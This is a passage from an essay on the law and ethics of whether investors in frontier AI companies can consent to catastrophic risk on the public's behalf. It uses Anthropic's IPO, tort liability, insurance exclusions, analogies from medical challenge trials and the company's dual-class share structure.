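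Economists also dispute the general link between AI and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not a single thing, so a forecast of growth doesn't translate neatly into a forecast of rates. Maresca (2025) modelled households that save partly because their wealth when AI arrives will affect how well they do afterwards. These households accept lower returns than they otherwise would, though interest rates still come under upward pressure. In a later model by Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero.

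Other critics doubt that people who expect doomsday would rush to spend their savings. They might plan for the futures in which they survive, because their plans matter only in those. If most people think this way, even the savings rate would reveal little about the danger they expect. And if it did reveal what they expect, it would not show that they had agreed to it, since people can spend their pensions because they think AI will kill them without consenting to that risk.

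### Lenders and strangers

Company law has a similar difference between investors and the public. Limited liability moves part of the risk of a company's failure from its shareholders to the people it owes money, only some of whom had a say in this.

A bank that lends to a company knows that it cannot collect from the shareholders, so it can read the accounts, charge more interest if the company looks shaky, insist on collateral or refuse to lend. If the company is small, it can ask the owner to guarantee the loan personally. Lawyers call the bank a *voluntary creditor* because it chose to deal with the company. An *involuntary creditor* is someone a company owes money because it injured them. If a delivery van hits a pedestrian, she becomes an involuntary creditor of the company that owns the van. She never saw its accounts, and nobody paid her for the risk that it would go bankrupt before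 it could pay her hospital bill.

A common defence of limited liability is that creditors could have negotiated for better terms. That defence fails for the pedestrian, who hasn't consented at all. Cheng (2014), in *An Economic Analysis of Limited Shareholder Liability in Contractual Claims*, rejects it even for people who deal with a company by choice, and proposes unlimited liability for contractual claims against companies that a few people own. One reason to doubt the defence is that a cleaner waiting for her wages agreed to work for the company but could hardly have bargained over its legal structure. If Cheng is right, lenders and suppliers have consented to less than the defence implies.

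Like the pedestrian, a person injured by a frontier model would have had no chance to negotiate with its developer, unless perhaps she was a customer. Anthropic's bankers and suppliers could demand higher prices or better terms after reading its risk factors, but a family that lost its savings because an AI agent broke into a bank could not have done so.

In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposed ending shareholders' limited liability for torts, which are wrongs such as negligence that entitle the victim to compensation. They wrote that people already generally acknowledged that limited liability encourages excessive risk-taking, because companies avoid the full cost of what they do. Most people thought this was necessary for raising capital efficiently, but Hansmann and Kraakman disagreed.

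Under their proposal, if a company could not pay its tort victims in full, shareholders would owe the shortfall in proportion to their shares. Someone who owned 1% of the company would owe 1% of the shortfall and no more, even if other shareholders couldn't pay. To stop investors from avoiding liability by selling when trouble appeared, the rule would apply to whoever held shares when the claims were filed or, if earlier, when the managers realized that claims were very likely.

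In the invented gamble, victims recover $1.5 trillion from the company and are short by $8.5 trillion. If shareholders had to cover that shortfall, one who had put in $8,300 would lose it all and owe about $47,000 more. Shareholders as a group would bear the whole $10 trillion if the model went wrong, so their average result would fall from a gain of $0.75 trillion to a loss of $0.1 trillion, the same as for everyone combined. They would then want the company to refuse the gamble. Many might not have $47,000, and victims would not recover whatever those shareholders couldn't pay.

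### Objections to making shareholders pay

Much of the criticism was practical. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that courts would struggle to enforce such a rule, because a court in one American state may have no authority over a shareholder in another whose only link to the case is owning stock. Her colleague Joseph Grundfest argued that the capital markets would defeat it, because shares in dangerous companies would move to foreign funds or to people with nothing to seize, while wealthy investors would use other contracts to get the same profits without owning the shares. Hansmann and Kraakman replied to both, but nobody has tested the rule on a company with millions of shareholders in dozens of countries.

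Some defenders of limited liability argue that companies rarely fail to compensate the people they injure, in part because insurers pay. Asbestos victims may be an exception. Even if the defenders are right about ordinary accidents, this is weak evidence about harms on the scale of $10 trillion, which no company has ever caused.

The libertarian lawyer Kinsella (2008) objects on moral grounds that people who call limited liability a state privilege must explain why a shareholder should answer for an employee's wrong when lenders, suppliers and others who helped the company do not. One answer is that shareholders elect the board and get the profits left over once everyone else has been paid. The point about electing the board is weak for Anthropic, because buyers in the public offering can't outvote the founders, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Someone with ten shares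 has no more control over whether Anthropic releases a model than a company that sells it electricity.

Glynn's *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* suggests making a company's top officers, rather than its shareholders, liable for its torts. This would put liability on the people who make the decisions. Their fortunes would cover only a tiny fraction of a $10 trillion harm, but the threat of losing everything they own might still change their decisions. However, companies often insure their executives or promise to pay their legal costs, and they would have strong reason to do so here.

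Either rule would influence frontier AI companies only through the risk of catastrophes that leave survivors, because shareholders would never have to pay for human extinction. A proportionate rule could make investors fear an engineered epidemic that kills a million people, and lower the share prices of companies that seemed careless about it.

### Liability rules for AI

An injured person usually has to show that a company was negligent, meaning it took less care than it reasonably should have. Kierans and colleagues point out that a company can be negligent even if its whole industry behaves the same way. In 1932, an American court ruled that a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver was a breach of duty, although many tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that safety standards AI companies now treat as voluntary could carry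 legal weight for similar reasons. They also think AI companies should be responsible when other people misuse their models, as nuclear operators are when they fail to secure a plant.

A company that takes every reasonable precaution may still leave a 1% chance of disaster, though, and under negligence law it would owe the victims nothing if the disaster happened. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should hold developers of the most advanced AI *strictly liable* for harms that arise from its distinctive dangers, so that they would pay even if they had been careful. Courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives.

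Strict liability doesn't help if the company can't pay, so Weil also proposed changing how courts use *punitive damages*, which they award on top of compensation. If a smaller accident revealed a risk of an uncompensable catastrophe, the company would pay extra for that risk. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, of which the victims could recover $1.5 trillion. The expected unrecoverable harm is 0.1% of the remaining $8.5 trillion, or $8.5 billion. Suppose there is also a 25% chance that the same fault first causes a smaller accident, such as the shutdown of a hospital network, that does $100 million of harm. For the company's expected punitive damages to equal $8.5 billion, a court would have to charge it about $34 billion for the hospital accident, since there is only a 25% chance that it will have to pay.

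Unlike the other proposals, this one could make shareholders consider the chance of extinction when deciding whether to buy. The company would pay while everyone was still alive, so the risk would cost shareholders money while money was still worth something.

The method has serious difficulties. A jury would have to settle on a probability of catastrophe, and published estimates differ so widely that each side could find an expert for its preferred figure. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the hospital example the ratio is 340 to one. The method also depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe, since otherwise no court would have had the chance to charge for the risk.

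### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and others who write about AI law also hope that insurers will make developers more careful. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that doesn't test its models properly, or charge it more. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to fire insurance. A householder who fireproofs her house also protects the neighbours, but she has no financial reason to consider that benefit. An insurer covering the whole street does, because it would pay for every house that burned. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers and many of their customers could gain from precautions that no single developer would pay for.

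That works only if insurers cover a large part of the loss, and Anthropic has warned that they may not. In the October version of its filing, it said that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms or at all. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage. The warning also appears in the amended filing of 10 November, where Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit drawn up two days later, cites it from page 53.

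Insurers have also been retreating from smaller AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage. Most of these policies belong to ordinary businesses that use AI rather than to AI developers, and insurers have begun selling separate AI cover. Insurers likewise excluded cyberattacks at first and later built a market for covering them.

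A similar market seems unlikely to develop for the largest harms. Insurers learn to price cyberattacks from thousands of earlier ones, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. An insurer's shareholders also have limited liability. If its policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has a reason to prevent accidents that cost $1 billion but no financial reason to care whether they cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. According to Bloomberg Law's article for companies that buy insurance, insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm "on a civilizational scale".

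In the Platkin lawsuit, four non-profit organizations are asking a court in San Francisco to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies to stop conduct the organizations say is unlawful, rather than to pay compensation. They quote the insurance warning as evidence of how large the harm could be. The warning also helps explain their choice of remedy, because damages are worth little if a company can't pay them and can't compensate people who have died.

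## Whether one person's consent can cover harm to another

The investors' money could not compensate the victims of a large catastrophe. A company that relied on its investors would therefore need their consent itself to make it permissible to endanger other people. That could work only if one person's consent could give up another person's claims, which the first premise of the argument denies.

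### Whose claim it is

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, describes the standard view that consent is a way of giving permission or waiving a right. The right belongs to someone, holds against someone and concerns some act. A patient who consents to an appendix operation permits her surgeon to cut her open and remove her appendix. Her consent does not permit him to remove a kidney, or a hospital visitor to do the operation. It also does not permit the surgeon to operate on the man in the next bed, because that man's right is not hers to waive.

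Philosophers disagree about what determines the scope of a person's consent. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, imagines letting a friend stay in her summer home while she is away. She has left a note in a kitchen drawer asking guests not to use the boat, but the friend never opens the drawer. If her intentions determine the scope of her consent, he may not take the boat out, though perhaps he may if what counts is what she managed to tell him. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, thinks that consent is behaviour expressing a person's will about how somebody else behaves, and that its scope depends on evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. On his view, whether the friend may use the boat depends on whether a note in a drawer is the sort of evidence that counts.

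All three answers are about which of her own claims the owner has given up. The friend would have no right to take the neighbour's boat under any of them, even if the owner wanted him to have it and told him so in writing.

The law has a similar principle, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a person who consents suffers no wrong. Courts use it to reject claims from people who freely accepted a danger. In Morris v Murray (1990), a man spent the afternoon drinking with a friend, then went up in a light aircraft that the friend was flying. The plane crashed and the pilot died. The English Court of Appeal refused the passenger compensation from the pilot's estate because he had willingly taken the risk. If the plane had hit a farmhouse, the passenger's consent would not have given the estate a defence against a claim by the farmer.

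### The passenger and the pedestrian

Suppose the driver in the earlier example is reckless rather than drunk, and the car hits a woman crossing the street. Because the passenger was willing to ride, he may have little to complain about if he breaks an arm, but his willingness still does not affect her claim.

A passenger who gives the driver petrol money pays for a ride, but no amount, whether £10 or £1 million, buys permission to endanger a bystander, because the driver never had that permission to sell. If the money helped the car reach her, she may have a claim against the passenger as well, but her claim against the driver remains. Money could change that claim only if she accepted it herself, as a stunt performer does when she agrees, for a fee, to let a car pass within inches of her.

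Now suppose that the pedestrian is the passenger's six-year-old daughter. He can waive some of her claims, for example by agreeing to let a dentist drill her tooth, but only for her benefit. She gains nothing from his getting a lift home, so the driver still can't cite the father's consent. It would be different if she were in the car with a burst appendix and her father asked the driver to hurry to the hospital. He could then accept some extra danger for her, because she needs to get there, but not for another child standing at the kerb.

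Suppose the pedestrian had first been a passenger. She rode with the driver across town, got out at her own street, and was hit when he turned the car round. She did consent to something, and the claim she gave up was her own, so the question is how far her consent extended. By getting in, she accepted the risks to herself during the ride. That is poor evidence that she was willing to be hit on the pavement afterwards, and no evidence at all if she got out because his driving frightened her. Her consent might well have covered an injury to her during the ride, but it would not have covered injuries to anyone else on the road.

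### Who can consent for someone else

Parents, agents and trustees sometimes consent on another person's behalf. A small child can't weigh up an operation, so the law usually lets her parents decide for her. They are supposed to use this power for her good, and it shrinks when the benefit would go to others. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* surveys the reasons ethicists give for enrolling children in medical trials without their informed consent, including the permission of a parent or guardian, long-term benefits for children as a group, and a reasonable relation between the risks and the knowledge gained. The paper treats all of these as necessary, so a parent's permission is not enough. American rules generally allow only small risks in trials that offer the child no benefit, so a mother who can consent to her daughter's heart surgery can't volunteer her for a dangerous experiment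 that would help only other children.

Adults can themselves *authorise* another person, which means giving that person the power to act on their behalf. This is different from giving up a claim against them. A woman who is moving abroad might authorise her brother to sell her flat. If he signs the contract, she has sold the flat, even if she never meets the buyer. She can take the power back, and it doesn't allow him to sell her car.

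Elected governments have something like the power to consent on other people's behalf. Voters choose them and can remove them, but a government's decisions also bind people who voted against it, so it is disputed whether an election amounts to consent. Trustees get their power from the person who set up the trust, or from a court, and must use it for the beneficiaries. A trustee may invest a beneficiary's inheritance in risky shares if the terms of the trust allow it, but may not consent to someone physically injuring the beneficiary.

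Shares in a frontier AI company give investors rights over the company, but no authority to consent to risk on the public's behalf. Nobody appointed investors to represent anyone else, and most of them invest for their own profit, which is a good reason to buy shares but not a reason to let them decide for strangers.

When a pension fund buys Anthropic shares for a retired teacher, its trustees have the authority to accept a financial risk on her behalf, but not a risk to her life. Anthropic's directors have a duty to consider other people's interests, but that duty does not give them the power to waive those people's claims. In the same way, drivers have a duty to look out for pedestrians but may not consent on their behalf.

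An investor who is also a parent comes closest to being able to consent for someone else. If she honestly believed that AI would cure her son's fatal illness, she might have the authority to accept some danger for him, as she would with a risky operation. She would have that authority because she is his mother, whether or not she owned shares, and it would not extend to her neighbour's son.

### Bystanders in medical research

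In a *human challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. The volunteers learn about the dangers and sign a consent form. If one of them carries the infection home, his wife may catch it even though she never consented.

*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that American research rules set no specific limit on the risks that a trial may impose on people like her and do not require their consent. In a 2005 article, *Medical research, risk, and bystanders*, the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman documented many ways in which medical research can affect people who take no part in it. In a later paper, *Beyond Human Subjects*, Kimmelman (2012) traced the gap to research policy's view of a trial as a private transaction between an investigator and a volunteer, with a review board as referee. Such transactions can harm outsiders,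 and Kimmelman argued that a research system should prevent those harms or at least arrange for the parties to bear them. He also raised the option of asking bystanders for their consent when researchers can identify them in advance, as they could with a volunteer's wife.

In 2016 two American research institutes, one of them run by the army, received a proposal to infect volunteers with Zika to test a vaccine, and asked an independent panel whether this could be ethical. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2017) reported the panel's view in *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* that the known risks to the volunteers looked comparable to those of early drug trials. They estimated that a volunteer had a 0.01% to 0.023% chance of developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and a 0.0003% chance of dying from it.

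The risks to other people were much worse. Zika can spread through sex and from a pregnant woman to her fetus. In an American registry, 6% of the infected pregnant women had a baby or fetus with birth defects, and a Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42% of cases. Nobody knew how long a volunteer could remain infectious. One report had found the virus in semen 93 days after infection, while most challenge trials confine volunteers for no more than 10 days.

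Shah and colleagues concluded that bystanders generally "cannot know about, protect themselves from, or consent to" the risks a trial poses to them, so a trial is reasonable only if it can reduce those risks to "near-zero". Malaria trials can do this by isolating volunteers until they test negative. The panel thought that a Zika trial might be justifiable, but not until researchers had shown that bystanders were unlikely to be harmed. Researchers later put Zika's usual infectious period at about 30 days, which made the risk to bystanders easier to manage.

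The volunteers' consent did not cover the risk to anyone else. The same was true of a patient dying of liver failure at the University of Wisconsin, whose doctors wanted to give him a monkey's liver until a human one became available. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, recalls that the review board was not very worried about the patient, who would soon die without the transplant. It worried that the transplant might bring a new infectious disease into the human population, which was unlikely but could have been catastrophic. The patient had good reason to accept the transplant, but his consent did not show whether everyone else should run that risk.

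Hausman argues that risks to third parties need different criteria from risks to volunteers, and that only representative institutions can make legitimate policies on third-party risks. He thinks hospital and university review boards are the wrong bodies for the job. SACHRP, a committee that advises the American health secretary, disagreed in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), which recommends that the boards identify and minimise risks to outsiders when these exceed the risks of ordinary life.

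*Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, Science, 2018) proposed a new review process. Shah complained in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that under the existing system "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. Under the proposal, agencies that fund research would watch for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and for studies whose risks are contentious and whose benefit to society depends heavily on circumstances. A small group of outside ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives would then judge whether each study was worth doing and what precautions it needed, and publish its opinion.

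### Which of these conditions an AI company could meet

Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions for special review. An AI company could fairly easily submit each new model to an independent panel and publish the panel's conclusions. System cards don't do this, because companies write them about their own products. A company could also make a respectable case that its work benefits society, since better medicines would help people everywhere. The panel would then ask whether narrower and safer systems could deliver the same medicines. Experts who run challenge trials set themselves a similar test in a 2015 survey, agreeing that a trial should go ahead only if there is no other way to get the information.

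Reducing the risk to near zero is much harder. Even Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low, so a company might argue that those models meet this standard. But if his estimate for the next decade is even roughly right, a company that builds superintelligence before it has a plan for controlling it would fall far short.

Many people think Hubinger is wrong, but uncertainty about the risk does not help the company. The Zika panel objected because nobody could rule out volunteers infecting others, and it expected the researchers to produce the missing evidence before they started. Anthropic's warnings about the limits of its own tests suggest that such evidence would be hard to produce for AI. A company can isolate a model during testing, as a malaria researcher isolates a volunteer, but it has no equivalent of a reliable blood test to show when it can safely end the isolation.

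Kimmelman's fallback was that the parties to the transaction should absorb the harm. AI companies can do that for copyright claims, but they could not do it for an engineered epidemic that killed a million people.

The research standards may be too strict to apply to AI. They are not settled even within medicine, where *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* found that some guidelines give bystanders little or no consideration and others protect them more than volunteers. Walen (2020), in *Using, Risking, and Consent*, argues that bystanders have a weaker claim to a veto than volunteers. Researchers normally need volunteers' consent because they use them to get results, whereas bystanders are at risk only as a side effect.

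Companies learn how a model behaves by releasing it, so the public may be subjects of an experiment in the case of ordinary failures, which companies study to improve the next model. This does not describe the risk of extinction well, because an AI company gains nothing from exposing the public to that risk and would gladly avoid it. On Walen's distinction the public are bystanders, and endangering them without their consent might be permissible if the expected good were great enough. The justification would then be the expected good, not anyone's consent. Under Walen's argument, volunteers cannot consent for bystanders, and investors could not either.

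### Whether investors have accepted the danger to themselves

The investors' consent might at least cover harm to the investors themselves. A passenger who knowingly gets into a reckless driver's car accepts the danger to himself, so an investor who read Anthropic's warning and bought the shares may seem to have accepted the danger to herself.

The passenger, however, could have avoided the danger by walking home. An investor can't enter or leave the danger by buying or selling shares. She is more like a resident of the town below the weak dam who buys shares in the company that owns it. She has chosen to tie some of her savings to the dam, but her house was already in the path of the water. If her money makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, she has chosen at most that slight increase.

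Courts have long distinguished knowing about a danger from accepting it. In Smith v Baker (1891), a workman was drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew that a stone might fall but stayed in the job, and one fell on him. The House of Lords held that continuing to work despite knowing the danger did not show that he had agreed to bear it. He could at least have escaped the danger by leaving the job, whereas the investor would still be in danger if she sold her shares.

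It is also hard to find the act by which she consented. On Dougherty's view, consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about what someone else does. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq usually buys them from another investor, by giving a broker an order with a price and a number of shares. The order does not express her will about what Anthropic may do to her body. If buying did waive her claim against being killed, selling would presumably restore it, and a day trader might lose and regain the claim several times in one day.

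Even an explicit waiver might not be enough. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, observe that research regulations around the world set no limit on the risks that consenting adults may take, yet most review committees consider some risks too high for anyone to accept. A committee that would not let researchers infect a volunteer with Ebola would presumably not accept a share purchase as grounds for exposing someone to a 10% chance of death.

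The companies' best reply is that a buyer who knows about the danger and helps to pay for it has weaker grounds for complaint. This seems right. A passenger who pays for the petrol and urges the driver on would sound hypocritical if he later complained about the speed. Similarly, a fund manager who read the warnings, bought $100 million of shares in the public offering and lobbied against regulation would be badly placed to protest that the company had risked his life.

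But a complaint can be correct even if the person making it is badly placed to object. The driver still should not have driven like that, and is partly to blame for the hypocrite's broken arm. The reply also weakens quickly the less the buyer knows or contributes. It has some force against the fund manager, little against a nurse who bought two shares from another investor, and none against the retired teacher whose pension fund bought shares without telling her.

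Suppose the reply succeeded completely and every shareholder had lost all right to object to being killed. Even if each of the 956 million shares in Anthropic's offering had gone to a different person, about seven billion people would not have bought one.

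## Whether buying shares amounts to agreeing to endanger others

Shareholders can't give up anyone else's claim against being endangered. Still, it seems natural to say that an investor who reads Anthropic's warnings and buys its shares has agreed to other people being endangered. Whether she has depends on what kind of act buying shares is, and there are at least four possibilities.

- A *waiver*: the buyer gives up claims of her own.
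- An *authorisation*: she gives the company's managers the power to act on her behalf.
- An *expression of approval*: she shows that she is in favour of what the managers do.
- A *contribution*: she provides money that helps them do it.

Agreeing to endanger other people can't mean waiving their claims against being endangered, because those claims belong to them. Contributing to something doesn't require agreeing to it, since a pacifist who pays her taxes contributes to the army. So buying shares amounts to agreeing to endanger others only if, in buying them, the buyer authorises the managers or expresses approval of what they are doing.

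People often authorise an act without approving of it, or the reverse. A client may authorise her lawyer to accept a settlement she thinks is unjust. A football fan may approve of every substitution the manager makes without having authorised any of them.

### The case for authorisation

Suppose three eighteenth-century merchants pay for a smuggling voyage. They know what the cargo is, choose the captain, and will split the profits. If the captain sinks a fishing boat while fleeing customs officers in the dark, the merchants can't say that his recklessness had nothing to do with them, because he was sailing on their behalf.

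Someone who bought Anthropic's shares in the public offering looks a little like one of the merchants, because she knew what the business was, supplied capital, and hoped to profit from what the managers did with it. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that safety might not keep up. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Reserving Up to 20% of Its IPO for Retail Investors* (2026) reports that, under the plan of 10 November, about $59 billion of a $61 billion offering would go to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling.

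But knowing about a risk, putting up money and hoping to profit are not enough to authorise it. A man who bets on a horse may know the jockey's habits and hope to profit from the ride, but he hasn't authorised the jockey to whip the horse. The owner might have, because she can tell the jockey to ease off and replace him if he ignores her. The merchants were like the owner, because they chose the captain and could have given him orders.

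The buyer also can't give a permission she doesn't have. If she may not expose strangers to a serious chance of death herself, she can't permit Anthropic's managers to do so, just as a man who steals a car can't make it all right for his friend to drive it. Her authorisation therefore couldn't make the danger permissible, but whether she authorised anything is a separate question. A shopkeeper who hires someone to burn down a rival's shop has no permission to give, but he is still responsible for the fire. If buying shares were like hiring the arsonist, the company would gain no defence and the buyer would share the blame.

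### What Anthropic's shareholders control

In American law, an agent acts on another person's behalf and subject to that person's control. Company directors do not fit this description well even when ordinary shareholders hold all the votes. In 1906 the English Court of Appeal sided with directors who refused to sell their company's business because they thought the sale was a bad idea, even though a simple majority of shareholders had voted for it. The court ruled this way because the company's articles put the directors in charge of its management and let shareholders overrule them only by a three-quarters majority. The law in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also puts the board in charge of managing a company.

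Shareholders usually have indirect control over a company because they elect its directors and can replace them. Anthropic's public shareholders have much less of this control. The company has five classes of shares, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that it is selling only one. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes who holds each class and what it can do.

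| Class | Intended holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

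The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, which wants them to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trustees use the Trust's single Class T share to elect four of the seven directors. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but they elect a majority of the board, which could.

The founders decide who gets the other three seats, and the outcome of most shareholder proposals, through their single Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that all Class A shareholders together, including the founders, would have 49.9% of the vote. The article's figures add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders, counting some options, which is more than Anthropic sold to the public in the offering.

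The seven founders normally decide by majority vote how to cast the Class F votes. Under the final prospectus, if they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders could therefore decide a question if the founders were deadlocked, but seven people with one vote each can't tie unless somebody leaves or abstains.

The founders' control could end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company would take back the Class F share, and Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Even then, shareholders could replace only about a third of the board each year, because it would be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report published by the Utah broadcaster KSL.

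It is less clear who could abolish the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed that it was in the trust's agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz, who read the filing later that month, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On any of these accounts, buyers in the public offering could not abolish the trust alone, since they bought only about 7% of the company.

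Some earlier investors had more influence. Before the offering, private investors who held voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. A fund with enough money to help choose a director and negotiate terms before it invests is closer to the position of the merchants than a person who bought ten shares through an app and accepted the terms as they were.

#### Whether buyers gave the managers a free hand

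A defender of the authorisation argument might say that the buyers knew they would have no control and bought the shares anyway, so they in effect authorised the managers to act as they saw fit. Similarly, a woman going abroad for a year may give her brother power of attorney over her savings and tell him to do whatever he thinks best. If he then lends the money to a loan shark, she bears some responsibility for the loan.

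But she controlled the savings before she gave him the power, and she can take that power back. A buyer of Anthropic's shares never had any say over which models the company builds, so she couldn't have handed that decision to anyone. She paid $83 for a share, and the money became the company's to spend. If she dislikes what it does, she can sell, but the new owner will have no more control than she had.

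This argument is also in tension with one of the main arguments for Anthropic's structure, which is that the founders keep control so that investors can't push the company into profitable decisions that are bad for humanity. Anthropic warned buyers that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for that reason. Everyone may well be safer if shareholders can't overrule a founder who wants to shelve a dangerous model. But to the extent that the founders can ignore the shareholders, they are not acting on the shareholders' authority.

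#### Other frontier AI companies

Buyers of shares in SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet are in a similar position. Elon Musk has a large majority of the votes at SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, although he owns less than a sixth of the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half of the votes at Alphabet because their shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet also sells a class of shares with no votes, so many of its shareholders have never had even a token say in what it does.

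The founders of those companies would lose votes if they sold enough of their shares. Anthropic's founders would keep 50.1% of the votes even if their stake shrank, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts whenever the company issues new Class A shares.

Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, give ordinary shareholders one vote per share, and no founder has a majority at either. Both are large investors in frontier AI, Amazon mainly through Anthropic and Microsoft mainly through OpenAI. Someone who owns Amazon shares may therefore have more influence over Amazon's dealings with Anthropic than a direct shareholder has over Anthropic, though for anyone without billions of dollars that influence is very small in either case.

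### Whether a purchase expresses approval

A person can approve of something she has no power to start or stop, so nothing in Anthropic's share structure prevents a purchase from expressing approval of the company. But people buy shares for very different reasons.

#### A retail buyer who read the warnings

*Retail investors* are individuals who invest their own money. They usually get 5% to 10% of the shares in an IPO, but Anthropic said in its 10 November filing that up to 20% could go to them, depending on demand. That was about 165 million shares by finanzen.at's calculation, worth $12.2 billion at the price expected then. Anthropic eventually sold more shares at a higher price, so retail investors paid about $16 billion if they got the full 20%.

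In NDTV Profit's *Robinhood In 'Food Fight' For Anthropic IPO Retail Allocation*, Robinhood's finance chief, Shiv Verma, argued that companies should set aside a lot of stock for individuals because they make up 20% to 25% of the equities market. He said that SpaceX had aimed for a retail allocation of 15% to 20%. Robinhood, a broker, wanted more shares for its clients.

Suppose one of these buyers read all 93 pages of risk factors and then ordered ten shares. She might think that the warnings are exaggerated and that Claude is a good product. She might believe the founders' claim that a careful company at the front of the field makes everyone safer. Or she might think there is a real chance that Anthropic will help kill millions of people, and accept that risk to their lives because the shares could double.

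Only the last of these buyers approves of endangering others. The other two approve of Anthropic because they think it isn't very dangerous, or that the world would be more dangerous without it. They could be badly wrong. A man who cheers on a speeding driver because he thinks the school is closed for the holidays may be careless, especially if he could easily have checked, but he doesn't approve of endangering children. All three buyers place the same share order, so Anthropic can't tell from it which kind of buyer it has.

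Other retail buyers have no view about Anthropic. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December. Some people buy shares in an IPO only to sell them within days. Robinhood's published rules treat a sale within 30 days as flipping and may bar the customer from new offerings for 60 days, which suggests that not all of its customers buy shares to support the companies.

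Access to shares at the offer price was also limited. Infobae's *Anthropic permitirá a pequeños inversores de Estados Unidos y otros 14 países* (2026) listed six brokerages in the United States and dozens of intermediaries in 14 other countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. Fidelity reportedly required customers to have at least $25,000 in qualifying assets. Even if every retail buyer had approved of the company and all its risks, that approval would have come from a fairly well-off group of people in rich countries.

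#### An index fund that must buy

An *index fund* holds the shares in a published list, such as the Nasdaq 100, so that its returns match the list's. When a company joins the list, the fund generally has to buy its shares, whatever the manager thinks of the company. Nasdaq announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

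Analysts expected these funds to buy a lot of stock:

- Berenberg, a German bank, estimated that funds tracking the main indexes could buy more than $19 billion of shares in the first month.
- Intropic, a research firm, estimated that such purchases could amount to 29% of the shares sold in the IPO.
- JPMorgan estimated on 1 December that index funds would have to buy about $12.7 billion of shares after Anthropic joined the Nasdaq 100.

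The first two estimates come from Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*. They cover several indexes, while JPMorgan's seems to cover only one. These are forecasts, and they can't be added to the retail figures to work out who owns the shares, because an index fund may buy its shares from the same people who got them in the offering.

None of these purchases is a sign of approval. If Anthropic had said in its prospectus that its next model was likely to kill a million people, the funds would still have had to buy the shares as long as the company stayed in the index. FTSE Russell and Nasdaq do choose the rules for their indexes, and both changed them in 2026 so that very large new companies could join sooner. But they select companies by things like size and where the shares trade, so inclusion isn't a judgement about whether a company's products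 are safe.

Index fund investors also made a choice, but they chose to own a small part of many companies. A man with $10,000 in a Nasdaq 100 fund owns shares in about 100 companies and might struggle to name 20 of them. He could have picked a fund that excludes AI companies, and he may deserve criticism for not doing so, but that does not mean he endorsed Anthropic.

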